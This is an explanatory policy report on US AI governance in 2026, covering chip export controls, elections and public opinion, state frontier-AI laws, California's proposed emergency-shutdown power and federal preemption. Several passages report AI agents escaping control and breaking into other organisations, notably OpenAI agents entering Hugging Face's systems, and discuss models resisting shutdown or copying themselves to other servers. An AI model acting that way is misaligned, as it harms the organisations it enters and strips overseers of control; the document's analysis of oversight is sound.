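Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before the government restricted sales to it. The Commerce Department had added no company to the Entity List since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), and it acted on Megaspeed only after lawmakers and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained publicly. The listing can block future purchases but cannot recover chips already sold.

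Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged in sworn testimony at a closed session on 1 December that some of the company's chips had ended up in China, according to Representative Gregory Meeks, cited in The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. Huang maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them.

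### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that could rent advanced chips did not need to smuggle them. In October 2023, the US Commerce Department restricted exports of these chips to other countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not make clear whether the rule covered rented computing power. *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, in the National Law Review, describes how data centres in Southeast Asia grew to meet the demand for rented chips.

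Commerce moved to close this gap in November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre worldwide that provides more than 12 million TPP (about 750 H100s or H200s) to companies based in China or certain other restricted countries. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading the chips across several buildings. If an operator refuses to explain how it checks its customers, the rule presumes that the exporter knows about the restricted use.

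The rule also applies to chips already installed abroad. An operator must get permission before it starts providing the restricted access, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that already provide it have 90 days to obtain a licence. Among existing chip controls, this rule is the most useful model for AI safety because it regulates who uses the computing power after the sale.

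At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 750 H100s could carry out about 10^25 operations in a year, one-tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. But as algorithms improved, Commerce would have to keep lowering the rental limit to get the same protection.

A court may strike down the rule. The Commerce Department had previously advised that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules, and it had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that this support suggests the department thought it needed a new law.

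The rule also repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation that Commerce had never enforced. The repeal changes little in practice, but it removes controls on exporting some advanced models' weights. Those controls would have applied after a model was trained, when chip restrictions are least effective.

### The chip bills

Members of both parties want to write stricter controls into law. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes the main proposals.

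| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Give Congress more say over chip exports |
| Chip Security Act | Make chipmakers track advanced chips and report suspected diversion |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment for China |
| Remote Access Security Act | Give Commerce clear authority over rented computing power |

A revised AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them, according to Lau and colleagues. Nvidia has already said it will require some foreign cloud providers to use its location-tracking technology.

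Supporters hope to attach these measures to the annual defence bill, which President Trump would find hard to veto. The Senate's version included the AI OVERWATCH Act in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The final bill may still leave the act out. A year earlier, Congress dropped the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for chips, from the final version.

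Congress was still considering the chip measures on 3 December. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, said the chance that at least a couple would pass was as high as 65 per cent (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026). He is an advocate, but the House leaders of both parties also support adding chip restrictions.

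### Whether controls aimed at China could reduce existential risk

The US government designed these controls to keep an advantage over China and other rivals. The 2018 law is meant to restrict exports that would make a "significant contribution to the military potential of any other country", as Meeks pointed out in a letter (Fox News, *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China's military*). The January 2026 rule cites the need to maintain American technological superiority. Even the dispute over the H200 was mainly about whether selling the chip would strengthen or weaken the American lead.

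A larger American lead over Chinese developers could still reduce existential risk. A company with Anthropic's policy on pausing might be more willing to pause if Chinese developers were further behind. Limiting the supply of chips could also leave fewer frontier developers to bring into an agreement. But both benefits depend on American companies using their lead to be careful, and export controls don't prevent them from using it to go faster.

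Critics also worry that the controls will give Huawei, which designs its own AI chips, a protected home market where it can improve them. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, argued in December 2025 that Huawei's apparent progress had relied on illegally obtained components and that its next chip would probably be worse (*US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*, The Straits Times). If he is right, the United States has more time to use its control of the chip supply, but a temporary setback at Huawei would not make that control permanent.

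Chip controls could serve a safety policy. The Commerce Department could make safety tests and incident reports a condition of a chip licence, much as the NIH attached safety rules to its grants. Location and customer checks could also help verify a shared pause or any limits agreed in US–China talks. China would have good reason to distrust checks that began as a way to hold it back, so it would probably want the same checks on American data centres.

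For existential risk, the most important change would be to apply customer checks and usage rules within the United States. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic systems broke into other organisations. Both companies are American, so export controls do not stop them from building larger clusters in the United States. Congress could require large domestic data centres to identify their main users and report the biggest training runs. Inspectors would still need access to the developer, because knowing where a chip is and who owns it is not enough to tell whether a model is safe.

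## Elections and public opinion

Congress will pass a safety rule, such as one requiring customer checks at American data centres, only if enough members think it right or expect voters to reward them for it. Voters can only replace the officials who might order a developer to stop a training run, and election dates are fixed long in advance.

### Why elections may handle existential risk badly

Members of the House face voters every two years, so a safety law that costs money now and prevents a disaster ten years later does little for their careers. The philosophers Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, add that politicians often depend on donors who also want quick results. Future generations, who have the most to lose from extinction, cannot vote.

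Politicians also have little to show voters when they prevent a disaster. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared US disaster spending with county results in presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparation, although the researchers estimated that each dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage.

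Voters can punish a government for handling a flood badly because most of them survive it, but no voters would survive to punish a government that let AI cause human extinction. Before that happened, a careless government could have the same record as a careful one. Voters can still react to smaller accidents, such as the Hugging Face break-in, if they hear about them and connect them to the risk of extinction.

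Porter and Gibbons also argue that most voters are "rationally ignorant", meaning that learning about politics takes more effort than it is worth to them. Suppose an election would change the risk of extinction by one percentage point. US agencies value preventing a death at $13 million, so the change would be worth $130,000 to each person. Andrew Gelman and colleagues estimated that one vote had, on average, about a one in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. A selfish voter would therefore gain about a fifth of a cent on average by choosing correctly, which is too little to justify spending an afternoon reading about the election.

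But the result depends on the voter being selfish. Someone who cared equally about all 340 million Americans would value the same vote at roughly $740,000 and would have a strong reason to study the subject. They would still have to work out which candidate would lower the risk, and experts give conflicting advice about that.

The argument about short terms fits asteroids better than AI. Porter and Gibbons describe most existential risks as distant, unlikely and complicated, and they use misaligned AI as their example of a complicated one. But if Hubinger's estimate is right, the danger from AI is neither distant nor unlikely, and most of today's voters would be among the victims. Voters who believed the forecast could therefore want protection for their own sake, even if they did not care about future generations.

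### Whether another system would do better

Porter and Gibbons start from a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose principles of justice without knowing what place they will have in society. These people must choose principles they would want every earlier generation to have followed, so they would care a great deal about avoiding existential catastrophe. They would know that voters are often ignorant and politicians short-sighted. But "no one currently knows" which political system minimises existential risk. Porter and Gibbons think this gives people a reason, though perhaps not a decisive one, to permit experiments with some non-democratic systems, but they do not conclude that democracies should abolish elections.

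Porter and Gibbons do not have existing autocracies in mind as alternatives to democracy. They accept that today's democracies arguably perform better, but doubt that democratic institutions are the reason. Experiments with alternatives would be hard to judge because nobody can observe which system prevents extinction. Researchers could only measure something indirect, such as whether a government makes well-informed decisions. The experiments would also be risky, since people who give up the power to remove their rulers may find it hard to get back, and Porter and Gibbons count permanent worldwide oppression as an existential catastrophe.

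In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp argue that decisions about existential risks should be more democratic. Both worked at university institutes that study existential risk, and they object that the field has relied on the values of a small and unusual group. For example, Bostrom's original definition would count a billion years of sustainable and fair living without major technological progress as an existential catastrophe, and they doubt that many people would agree. They accept that an unrepresentative view may be correct, but think it risky to rely on one when so much is uncertain, especially if it could justify dangerous emergency measures.

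Their argument seems at least as strong when applied to AI companies. If some of the people building AI believe it has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, they are accepting that risk for eight billion people who never agreed to it. The public might accept only a much smaller risk, or none.

The public can also take part through panels of randomly chosen citizens. A panel of 100 could spend several weeks questioning experts. Each member would have a hundredth of the votes, and so much more reason to study the issue than a voter with a one-in-60-million chance of deciding an election. None would need to seek re-election. Cremer and Kemp favour deliberative methods of this general kind, and Porter and Gibbons cite Alexander Guerrero's case for choosing legislators by lottery, so the two papers are less opposed than they first appear. An advisory panel would still need elected politicians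 to act on its advice.

### What Americans worry about

In the NBC exit poll of November 2026, two-thirds of American voters said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). That answer could reflect concern about extinction, job losses or children's use of chatbots.

Earlier polls by YouGov, Rethink Priorities, Gallup and Reuters/Ipsos help to separate these worries. All four organisations asked American adults.

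| Pollster and date | Sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | 20,810 | How concerned are you that AI will end the human race? | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| Rethink Priorities, June 2023 | About 2,400 | Which of several threats is most likely to cause human extinction? | About 4% chose AI |
| Gallup, spring 2025 | 3,128 | Should government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slows? | 80% yes |
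| Reuters/Ipsos, August 2025 | 4,446 | Are you concerned that AI will put too many people out of work permanently? | 71% concerned |
| Reuters/Ipsos, August 2025 | 4,446 | Are you concerned about how much electricity AI needs? | 61% concerned |

The first two results are compatible. Many people said they were worried about extinction when a pollster raised it, but few considered AI the most likely cause. Both polls are old, and worry may well have grown since the break-ins and Coxon's resignation. Gallup's 80 per cent is impressive because the question mentioned a downside. But it also combined safety with data security, so someone worried about stolen bank details would have answered the same way as someone worried about loss of control.

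In a nationally representative survey of 1,000 adults in August 2026, 65 per cent opposed building data centres in their own community, according to The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Opposition was 76 per cent among Democrats and 52 per cent among Republicans, so the issue divided the parties less sharply than many others do.

The researchers also asked people to explain their opposition in their own words. The most common reason was environmental damage (28 per cent), followed by quality of life (15 per cent) and utility costs (10 per cent). Another 13 per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry, including one person who wanted AI "proven safe" before large-scale use. This last group could include people who fear extinction, but it could also include people with many other complaints, so at most about one person in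 eight gave a reason that reflected that fear.

Opposition to data centres may reflect more than worry about water or noise. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* calls them a "convenient proxy" for larger arguments about the future. This is plausible because data centres are one of the few parts of the AI industry that residents can vote on directly. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed having a data centre nearby, while those who expected AI to help society were more open to it. But data centres could also affect people's views of AI, since a higher electricity bill may turn someone against the technology.

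### What the midterm elections showed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats also gained six governorships, bringing their total to 30, their first majority since 2011. On the same day, voters approved nearly every local measure to restrict data centres.

In the NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily in their choice of candidate. Lau and colleagues write that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports that 56 per cent of exit-poll respondents called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor".

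That is a lot of voters for a subject that few candidates used to mention. The figure is easy to overrate, though, because the question combined two subjects and voters could call any number of things a major factor. Roughly nine in ten called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living (CBS News, 2026). When voters had to choose one most important issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

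An issue can also matter to voters without changing their votes. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed having a new data centre nearby, yet they mostly voted for Republican candidates.

President Trump's unpopularity explains much of the result. CBS News (2026) called the election a referendum on him, driven partly by frustration with the economy. About four in ten of the roughly 80,000 voters surveyed in the AP Voter Poll said they had voted to express opposition to him (Boston 25 News, *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). Democrats would probably have done well even if nobody had mentioned AI.

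Opposition to data centres may have helped Democrats in some states. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won after spending millions on advertisements calling his Republican opponent, Senator Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott had once promoted the state as the centre of AI development. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) describes how he proposed restricting data centres in rural areas under attack from the Democrat Gina Hinojosa. He still lost to her. But Democrats were gaining across the country, so these victories alone do not show that the message worked.

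The August survey offers a somewhat better test. Among opponents of data centres, 48 per cent planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25 per cent for the Republican. Part of that gap exists because Democrats dislike data centres more, but the researchers found that opponents were more likely to favour Democrats even after accounting for party, ideology and demographic differences. Still, some people may have come to oppose data centres because a candidate they already liked opposed them.

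The election is good evidence that politicians can campaign against AI companies and win, but weak evidence that voters want to reduce existential risk, because none of these polls separated that aim from the desire for cheaper electricity or more control over tech companies. A useful exit poll would have tested whether voters would accept slower medical research or economic growth to lower the risk of extinction.

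### What the campaign money bought

Two networks of political committees spent heavily on AI policy. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that it had $125 million from donors including Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stricter oversight, and its affiliate Public First Action had raised $80 million. Anthropic gave $40 million of that, which was less than six hours of its revenue at its July rate.

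NDTV Profit gives the results soon after the election, with two of Leading the Future's races still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates backed for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41 | 10 |

Leading the Future's 85 per cent success rate is a poor measure of its influence, because many of its candidates held safe seats. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept which found that only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

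Alex Bores, who had designed New York's AI law, lost a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan in June. It was the networks' most expensive race. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million, roughly a quarter of its total, to support him.

The victory hurt Leading the Future. OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman backed out of a planned second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, later distanced himself from it. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that an allied committee spent $4.8 million in the autumn on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. Graham lost, although Trump had carried the state by 18 points in 2024.

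Donors could not count on the winners to support their positions either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then endorsed state AI rules that its funders opposed. Public First's successes may last longer, because two of the new House members it supported, Scott Wiener in California and Manny Rutinel in Colorado, had already written AI laws in their states.

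Both networks promote AI and depend largely on money from the technology industry, so their contest was mostly about how strictly to regulate AI. Individuals with aims beyond AI spent much more. NDTV Profit puts Elon Musk's spending at more than $445 million, nearly four times what the two networks spent together, while Capital B puts it at $474 million. Miller and colleagues report that about $224 million of Musk's money went to Republicans in Texas, who lost almost every statewide race.

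Money may achieve more after an election, when fewer people are watching. A donor who cannot persuade a majority may still persuade enough senators to block a bill, or enough legislators to weaken a clause. But legislators now have evidence that voters dislike the industry. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective, a former adviser to President Biden, expects them to fear voters more than pro-AI spending. Jacquez wants stricter rules, but Graham's defeat supports his prediction.

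### What the winners can do before 2029

Desjardins and Anderson report in *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* that candidates raced to shape policy on data centres during the campaign. According to CBS News, Brown and Hinojosa were among the winners who made the issue central to their campaigns. President Trump's term runs until January 2029, and the winners' powers until then vary greatly by issue.

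| Issue | What the winners can do before 2029 | Likely effect on existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres and electricity bills | States and cities can restrict construction | Indirect at most |
| Children's use of chatbots and social media | States can legislate; a federal law needs the president or a two-thirds vote | Little |
| AI companies' conduct and the Nvidia scandal | Congressional committees can demand documents and testimony from January 2027 | Useful if they ask about dangerous incidents |
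| Audits of frontier models and power to stop them | A federal law needs the president or a two-thirds vote | Direct |

The winners can therefore act most easily on the issues that have least to do with extinction, partly because of what they promised. Annie Andrews, who beat Graham, campaigned for stronger protection for children online and phone-free schools. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat backed by Leading the Future, called for federal safeguards and said AI could "destroy our kids". Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican backed by Public First, introduced legislation on testing AI systems for nuclear-related dangers, an issue closer to catastrophic risk.

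Investigations are the main exception, because committees can conduct them without the president's signature. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats and outside groups want oversight of chip exports, surveillance, and AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents. Senator Ed Markey said Democrats would issue a large number of subpoenas. A committee could, for example, ask OpenAI what led to its September pause and compare the sworn answer with internal records. Voters would then know more about the pause by the next election.

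If a company refused to comply with a congressional subpoena, the House or Senate could hold it in contempt, but the Justice Department, which answers to the president, would decide whether to prosecute. Congress could sue instead, which might take years. Most companies would probably hand over at least some records to avoid the publicity, but a committee still could not order them to change how they train a model.

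A federal safety law is harder to pass. The new Congress inherits the unfinished rewrite of the FRONTIER Act, and a filibuster or a veto could still block it. Democrats' best chance may be to attach a modest measure, such as compulsory incident reports, to a spending bill that President Trump wants to sign. Some Republicans have an electoral reason to help, since about half of their party's voters oppose local data centres. But if Democrats make AI a partisan issue, those voters may start to follow Republican leaders on it.

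The 2028 presidential election may matter more for federal AI safety law than the 2026 midterms did. The winner takes office on 20 January 2029. Brad Carson, who leads Public First with the former Republican congressman Chris Stewart, expects AI safety to be a litmus test for candidates. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, whom some Democrats see as a contender, said after his re-election that tech titans were building bunkers while warning that their own technology "risks human extinction".

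## State laws and federal attempts to override them

States can regulate AI without waiting for a new president, just as Maryland in 1977 and New York in 1978 regulated recombinant DNA without waiting for Congress. Those laws applied to companies as well as universities. Several states have now passed laws on frontier AI, but since 2025 the Trump administration and its allies in Congress have repeatedly tried to override state AI laws.

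### Why states can act

Each state has a general power to protect the health and safety of its residents, while Congress must rely on powers listed in the Constitution. Rubenstein, in *Federalism & Algorithms*, argues that most AI rules will fall comfortably within this state power. He adds that a federal law can displace a state law, but if Congress fails to pass an AI law, the states remain free to pass their own.

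Some states also have markets that developers can't easily give up. California is the world's fourth-largest economy and home to 32 of the top 50 AI companies, according to the Governor of California (2025). A developer could move its headquarters to Texas, as Tesla did in 2021, but it would still want Californian customers.

The same wealth gives California a reason to regulate the industry lightly. The L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. That money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus, so a governor who halted a leading model might reduce the state's tax revenue.

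The Constitution limits how far a state can regulate beyond its borders. It gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts have long held that this power restricts state laws even where Congress has not acted. A state may not favour its own businesses over outsiders or burden interstate trade far more than the local benefit justifies. Courts have also struck down some laws that directly controlled transactions in other states.

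In 2023 the Supreme Court narrowed the limits on state laws that affect businesses in other states when it upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens. California produces almost none of the pork it eats, so the law mostly affected farmers elsewhere, but the court held that this alone did not make it invalid. By the same reasoning, California could probably set safety conditions for any model sold there. It would have a weaker claim to regulate a Texas company that was training a model in Tennessee and had not yet sold it, even though a model could escape at that stage.

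### What the state laws require

| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations; the heaviest duties apply above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish and follow a safety plan, report serious incidents, assess the risks of internal use, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Large frontier developers | Register, publish and follow a safety plan, report incidents within 72 hours | January 2027, with registration from November 2026 |
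| SB 315 (Illinois) | Frontier developers | Undergo a yearly outside audit | Audits from 2028 |
| SB 813 (California) | Organisations that assess AI models for safety | Meet state conditions for doing this work | Governor ordered agencies to speed it up in September 2026 |
| AB 1405 (California) | AI auditors | Join a state register and meet standards of independence | Governor ordered agencies to speed it up in September 2026 |

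SB 53 directly addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines much as the FRONTIER Act does, and its definition includes a model evading its developer's control. Large developers must also send summaries of the risks from models they use internally to the state, so officials could learn about a danger before the company released the model. The California Legislature exempted these summaries from the state's public-records law. The exemption may make companies more candid, but it also prevents outsiders from checking what they report.

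California's SB 53 normally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent (California Assembly, 2025). It counts a loss of control as an incident only if it causes death or injury. It also counts some cases in which a model deceives its developer, but only when the deception shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. OpenAI's agents hurt nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so the company could have argued that it had no duty to report the break-in. A law meant to give early warning of a disaster should require developers to report near misses.

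The penalties are small compared with what the largest companies earn. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. Anthropic earned that much in about eight minutes at its July rate. New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

SB 813 and AB 1405 help create a supply of qualified auditors, but neither requires frontier developers to be audited. Illinois has that requirement, which may be the most useful of these duties because an auditor can find faults that the developer has missed or would rather not report.

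None of the five laws gives officials emergency power to stop a model. New York came closest with a 2025 bill that would have barred the release of models that posed an "unreasonable" risk of deadly or costly incidents (Fu and Phillips-Robins, *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, 2025). The final version, the RAISE Act, left that ban out.

### California's proposed kill switch

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. Two years later, after the Hugging Face break-in, he changed course and ordered an expert panel to develop new safety measures (Chen, 2026, *California governor wants to implement a kill switch for frontier AI models*).

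The state published its recommendations in November, after consulting four outside experts. They would let officials order an emergency shutdown, known as a "kill switch". UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* and the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan describe how the power would work:

- The developer has the first duty to contain a dangerous model.
- If it refuses or fails, officials can order a halt. They need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people will lose control.
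- The order takes effect at once. The developer can ask a court to suspend it.
- Officials must use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and lift the order once the danger has passed.
- The state's Office of Emergency Services then investigates and updates its safety guidance.

Developers would have to plan with the cloud companies that run their models how to stop training, disable autonomous agents and cut off access under such an order. Independent testers would regularly check that a model could not resist a shutdown or copy itself to other servers. These tests are at least as important as the legal power, since an order is useless if nobody can carry it out. According to Al Bayan, the state concedes that it would struggle to stop a model already running on independent servers.

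Other recommendations would help officials learn of a danger in time. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical incident, and that contractors and former employees would gain whistleblower protection. The state might also assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire them. Rif Saurous of the testing organisation METR told a state senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies because they want to keep working with them.

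According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), California could also cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI and make developers disclose how much computing power they devote to automated research. These measures would address an intelligence explosion more directly than any existing American law. The cap would be hard to define because engineers at some companies already use AI to write most of their code, so officials would have to decide how much human involvement is enough.

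Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objected to kill-switch proposals because they didn't make clear who would give the order, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. California's plan, published a month later, partly answers this objection, but its standard of "compelling evidence" is open to interpretation. Officials may have only a few worrying test results and a company's assurance that it has fixed the fault. A judge may suspend the order the same day if they act on a hunch, but waiting for proof may take too long.

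The plan has no legal force yet. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December 2026, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, said he would work with them to turn the plan into law. A California bill signed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. An urgent bill can take effect immediately, but it needs a two-thirds vote in both houses.

The state's Legislative Analyst's Office has also described a proposed ballot measure that would create a commission to oversee frontier AI companies. The commission could issue emergency orders and, in limited circumstances, delay an increase in a model's capabilities. It would review plans for preventing both job losses and loss of control, which could leave it with less attention for each.

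### Suing a developer

State courts can also put pressure on developers. Suppose an escaped model disabled a hospital's computers and patients died. Their families could sue the developer for negligence, a claim based mostly on state law made by judges. They would have to prove that the developer owed the patients reasonable care, failed to provide it and thereby caused the deaths.

The families could cite the safety plan that SB 53 requires a large developer to publish as evidence of carelessness, especially if the company had ignored it. Proving causation would be easier if the model had acted on its own. If a criminal had directed it, the developer would blame the criminal. The hospital might also sue for lost income, but many states do not let plaintiffs recover purely financial losses from a company with which they had no prior relationship.

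The families could instead claim that the model was a defective product, in which case they would not have to prove carelessness. But the court would have to accept that software is a product, and if the model escaped from a test, the claim would also be harder to make because the developer had not yet sold it.

Damages can make companies more careful without any official deciding in advance what they should do. But they work badly for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a one-in-1,000 risk of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company's expected damages are only $1 billion, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on removing the risk, even though society would gain if it spent up to $10 billion.

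Human extinction would leave nobody to sue and no court to award damages, so the company's expected payment would be zero. The company would still lose everything, but the threat of a lawsuit would give it no additional reason to prevent the disaster.

To get around this problem, the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts add punitive damages in smaller cases where a developer risked a much larger disaster. For instance, if one $10 trillion disaster were expected for every 100 accidents of a certain kind, a court would add $100 billion to the damages for each accident. But the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, which would usually limit them to less than $100 million for an accident that cost $10 million. Courts would also have to guess how close each accident had come to catastrophe.

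A state can also sue without waiting for a victim to do so. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and missed signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack.

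According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, Bonta argues that OpenAI broke California's unfair-competition law by misleading people about safety and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems. He also argues that the company's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it endangers a considerable number of people and its possible harm outweighs its value.

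A company might avoid a charge of deception by promising less, but that would not protect it from a nuisance claim. Nuisance is an old and flexible legal doctrine, so it is hard to predict how a judge will apply it to AI. A California appeals court used it in 2017 to hold former manufacturers responsible for lead paint in old houses, while Oklahoma's supreme court refused in 2021 to extend it to an opioid manufacturer.

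The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of the roughly 80 losses of control that OpenAI reported to the state as one violation, the two named defendants would owe a total of only about $400,000. But courts can count violations in other ways. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson by counting individual misleading communications about a medical implant as violations.

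Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that California Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models and give up any profits from the risky practices. An order to change testing would do more for safety than a fine. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That complaint is fair, and it is a good argument for a law that covers all of them.

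No court has ruled on the claims, and a contested case could last for years, but the public has already learned of the 80 incidents from the complaint. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats also won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas in November, so more states may bring similar suits. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI, but over harm to chatbot users.

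### How Washington tried to override state laws

In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz of Texas put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a large budget bill. Seventeen Republican governors objected, and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee argued that it would let technology companies keep exploiting children and artists. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

Republican leaders in the House considered putting a similar ban into the annual defence bill that autumn. *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (Sanders and Schneier, 2025) describes an outpouring of opposition, including from Republican state leaders. Congress passed the defence bill without the ban.

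President Trump then tried to act without Congress. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, responded that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

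EPIC is right about the order itself, because the task force can only ask a judge to strike down a state law, and it needs a legal ground, such as a conflict with a federal statute or an excessive burden on trade between states. The threat to withhold funding could still influence states that badly want the money.

On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission offered a possible ground for overriding state AI laws. It voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed statement that a law such as Colorado's AI Act is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme, Broadband Breakfast reports. The commission relies on its power over deceptive practices. It argues, roughly, that a state requires a developer to deceive people when it makes the developer change a model's truthful answers to prevent bias.

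Courts need not accept that argument, because a policy statement does not have the force of a statute. Since 2024 federal judges have also had to interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. Even if courts did accept the argument, it would hardly affect SB 53, which does not specify what a developer's model should output.

Federal pressure may have had an effect in Colorado. The state's 2024 AI Act would have required developers and users of AI to guard against discrimination in decisions about jobs, housing, health care and similar matters. xAI and the Justice Department sued to block it. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

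The lawsuits may have led Colorado to replace its act sooner, but they were probably not the only cause. Polis had expressed doubts when he signed the original, and in August 2025 he called a special legislative session to consider changes. Legislators delayed the law at that session, well before the task force existed. Because the act was about discrimination, replacing it had little bearing on existential risk.

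As of 29 November 2026, neither the task force nor the commission's theory had led to a court ruling. Congress may therefore have to decide whether to override state laws, and the rewritten FRONTIER Act before it would leave stricter ones in force.

### How Congress treated earlier technologies

Congress has settled this kind of dispute before. Fu and Phillips-Robins, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, studied several examples.

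| Technology | What had happened | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Military and civilian planes flying under separate rules had collided | Gave one federal agency control of the airspace in 1958 |
| Car emissions | California had set limits and other states were preparing theirs | Overrode state limits in 1967 but let California seek exemptions |
| Food labels | Many states were considering different rules in the late 1980s | Set tough national rules that states could enforce but not change |
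| Genetically modified food | Vermont's labelling law had just taken effect | Replaced it with a much weaker national rule |
| Nuclear power | Reactor accidents had raised safety concerns | Created an expert regulator with two inspectors at every commercial plant |

They find that Congress replaced state rules with federal ones in nearly every case. Banning state laws without replacing them is unusual and may be unconstitutional, since the Supreme Court requires Congress to regulate private conduct itself when it overrides state law. Cruz's moratorium contained no federal rules to replace the state laws.

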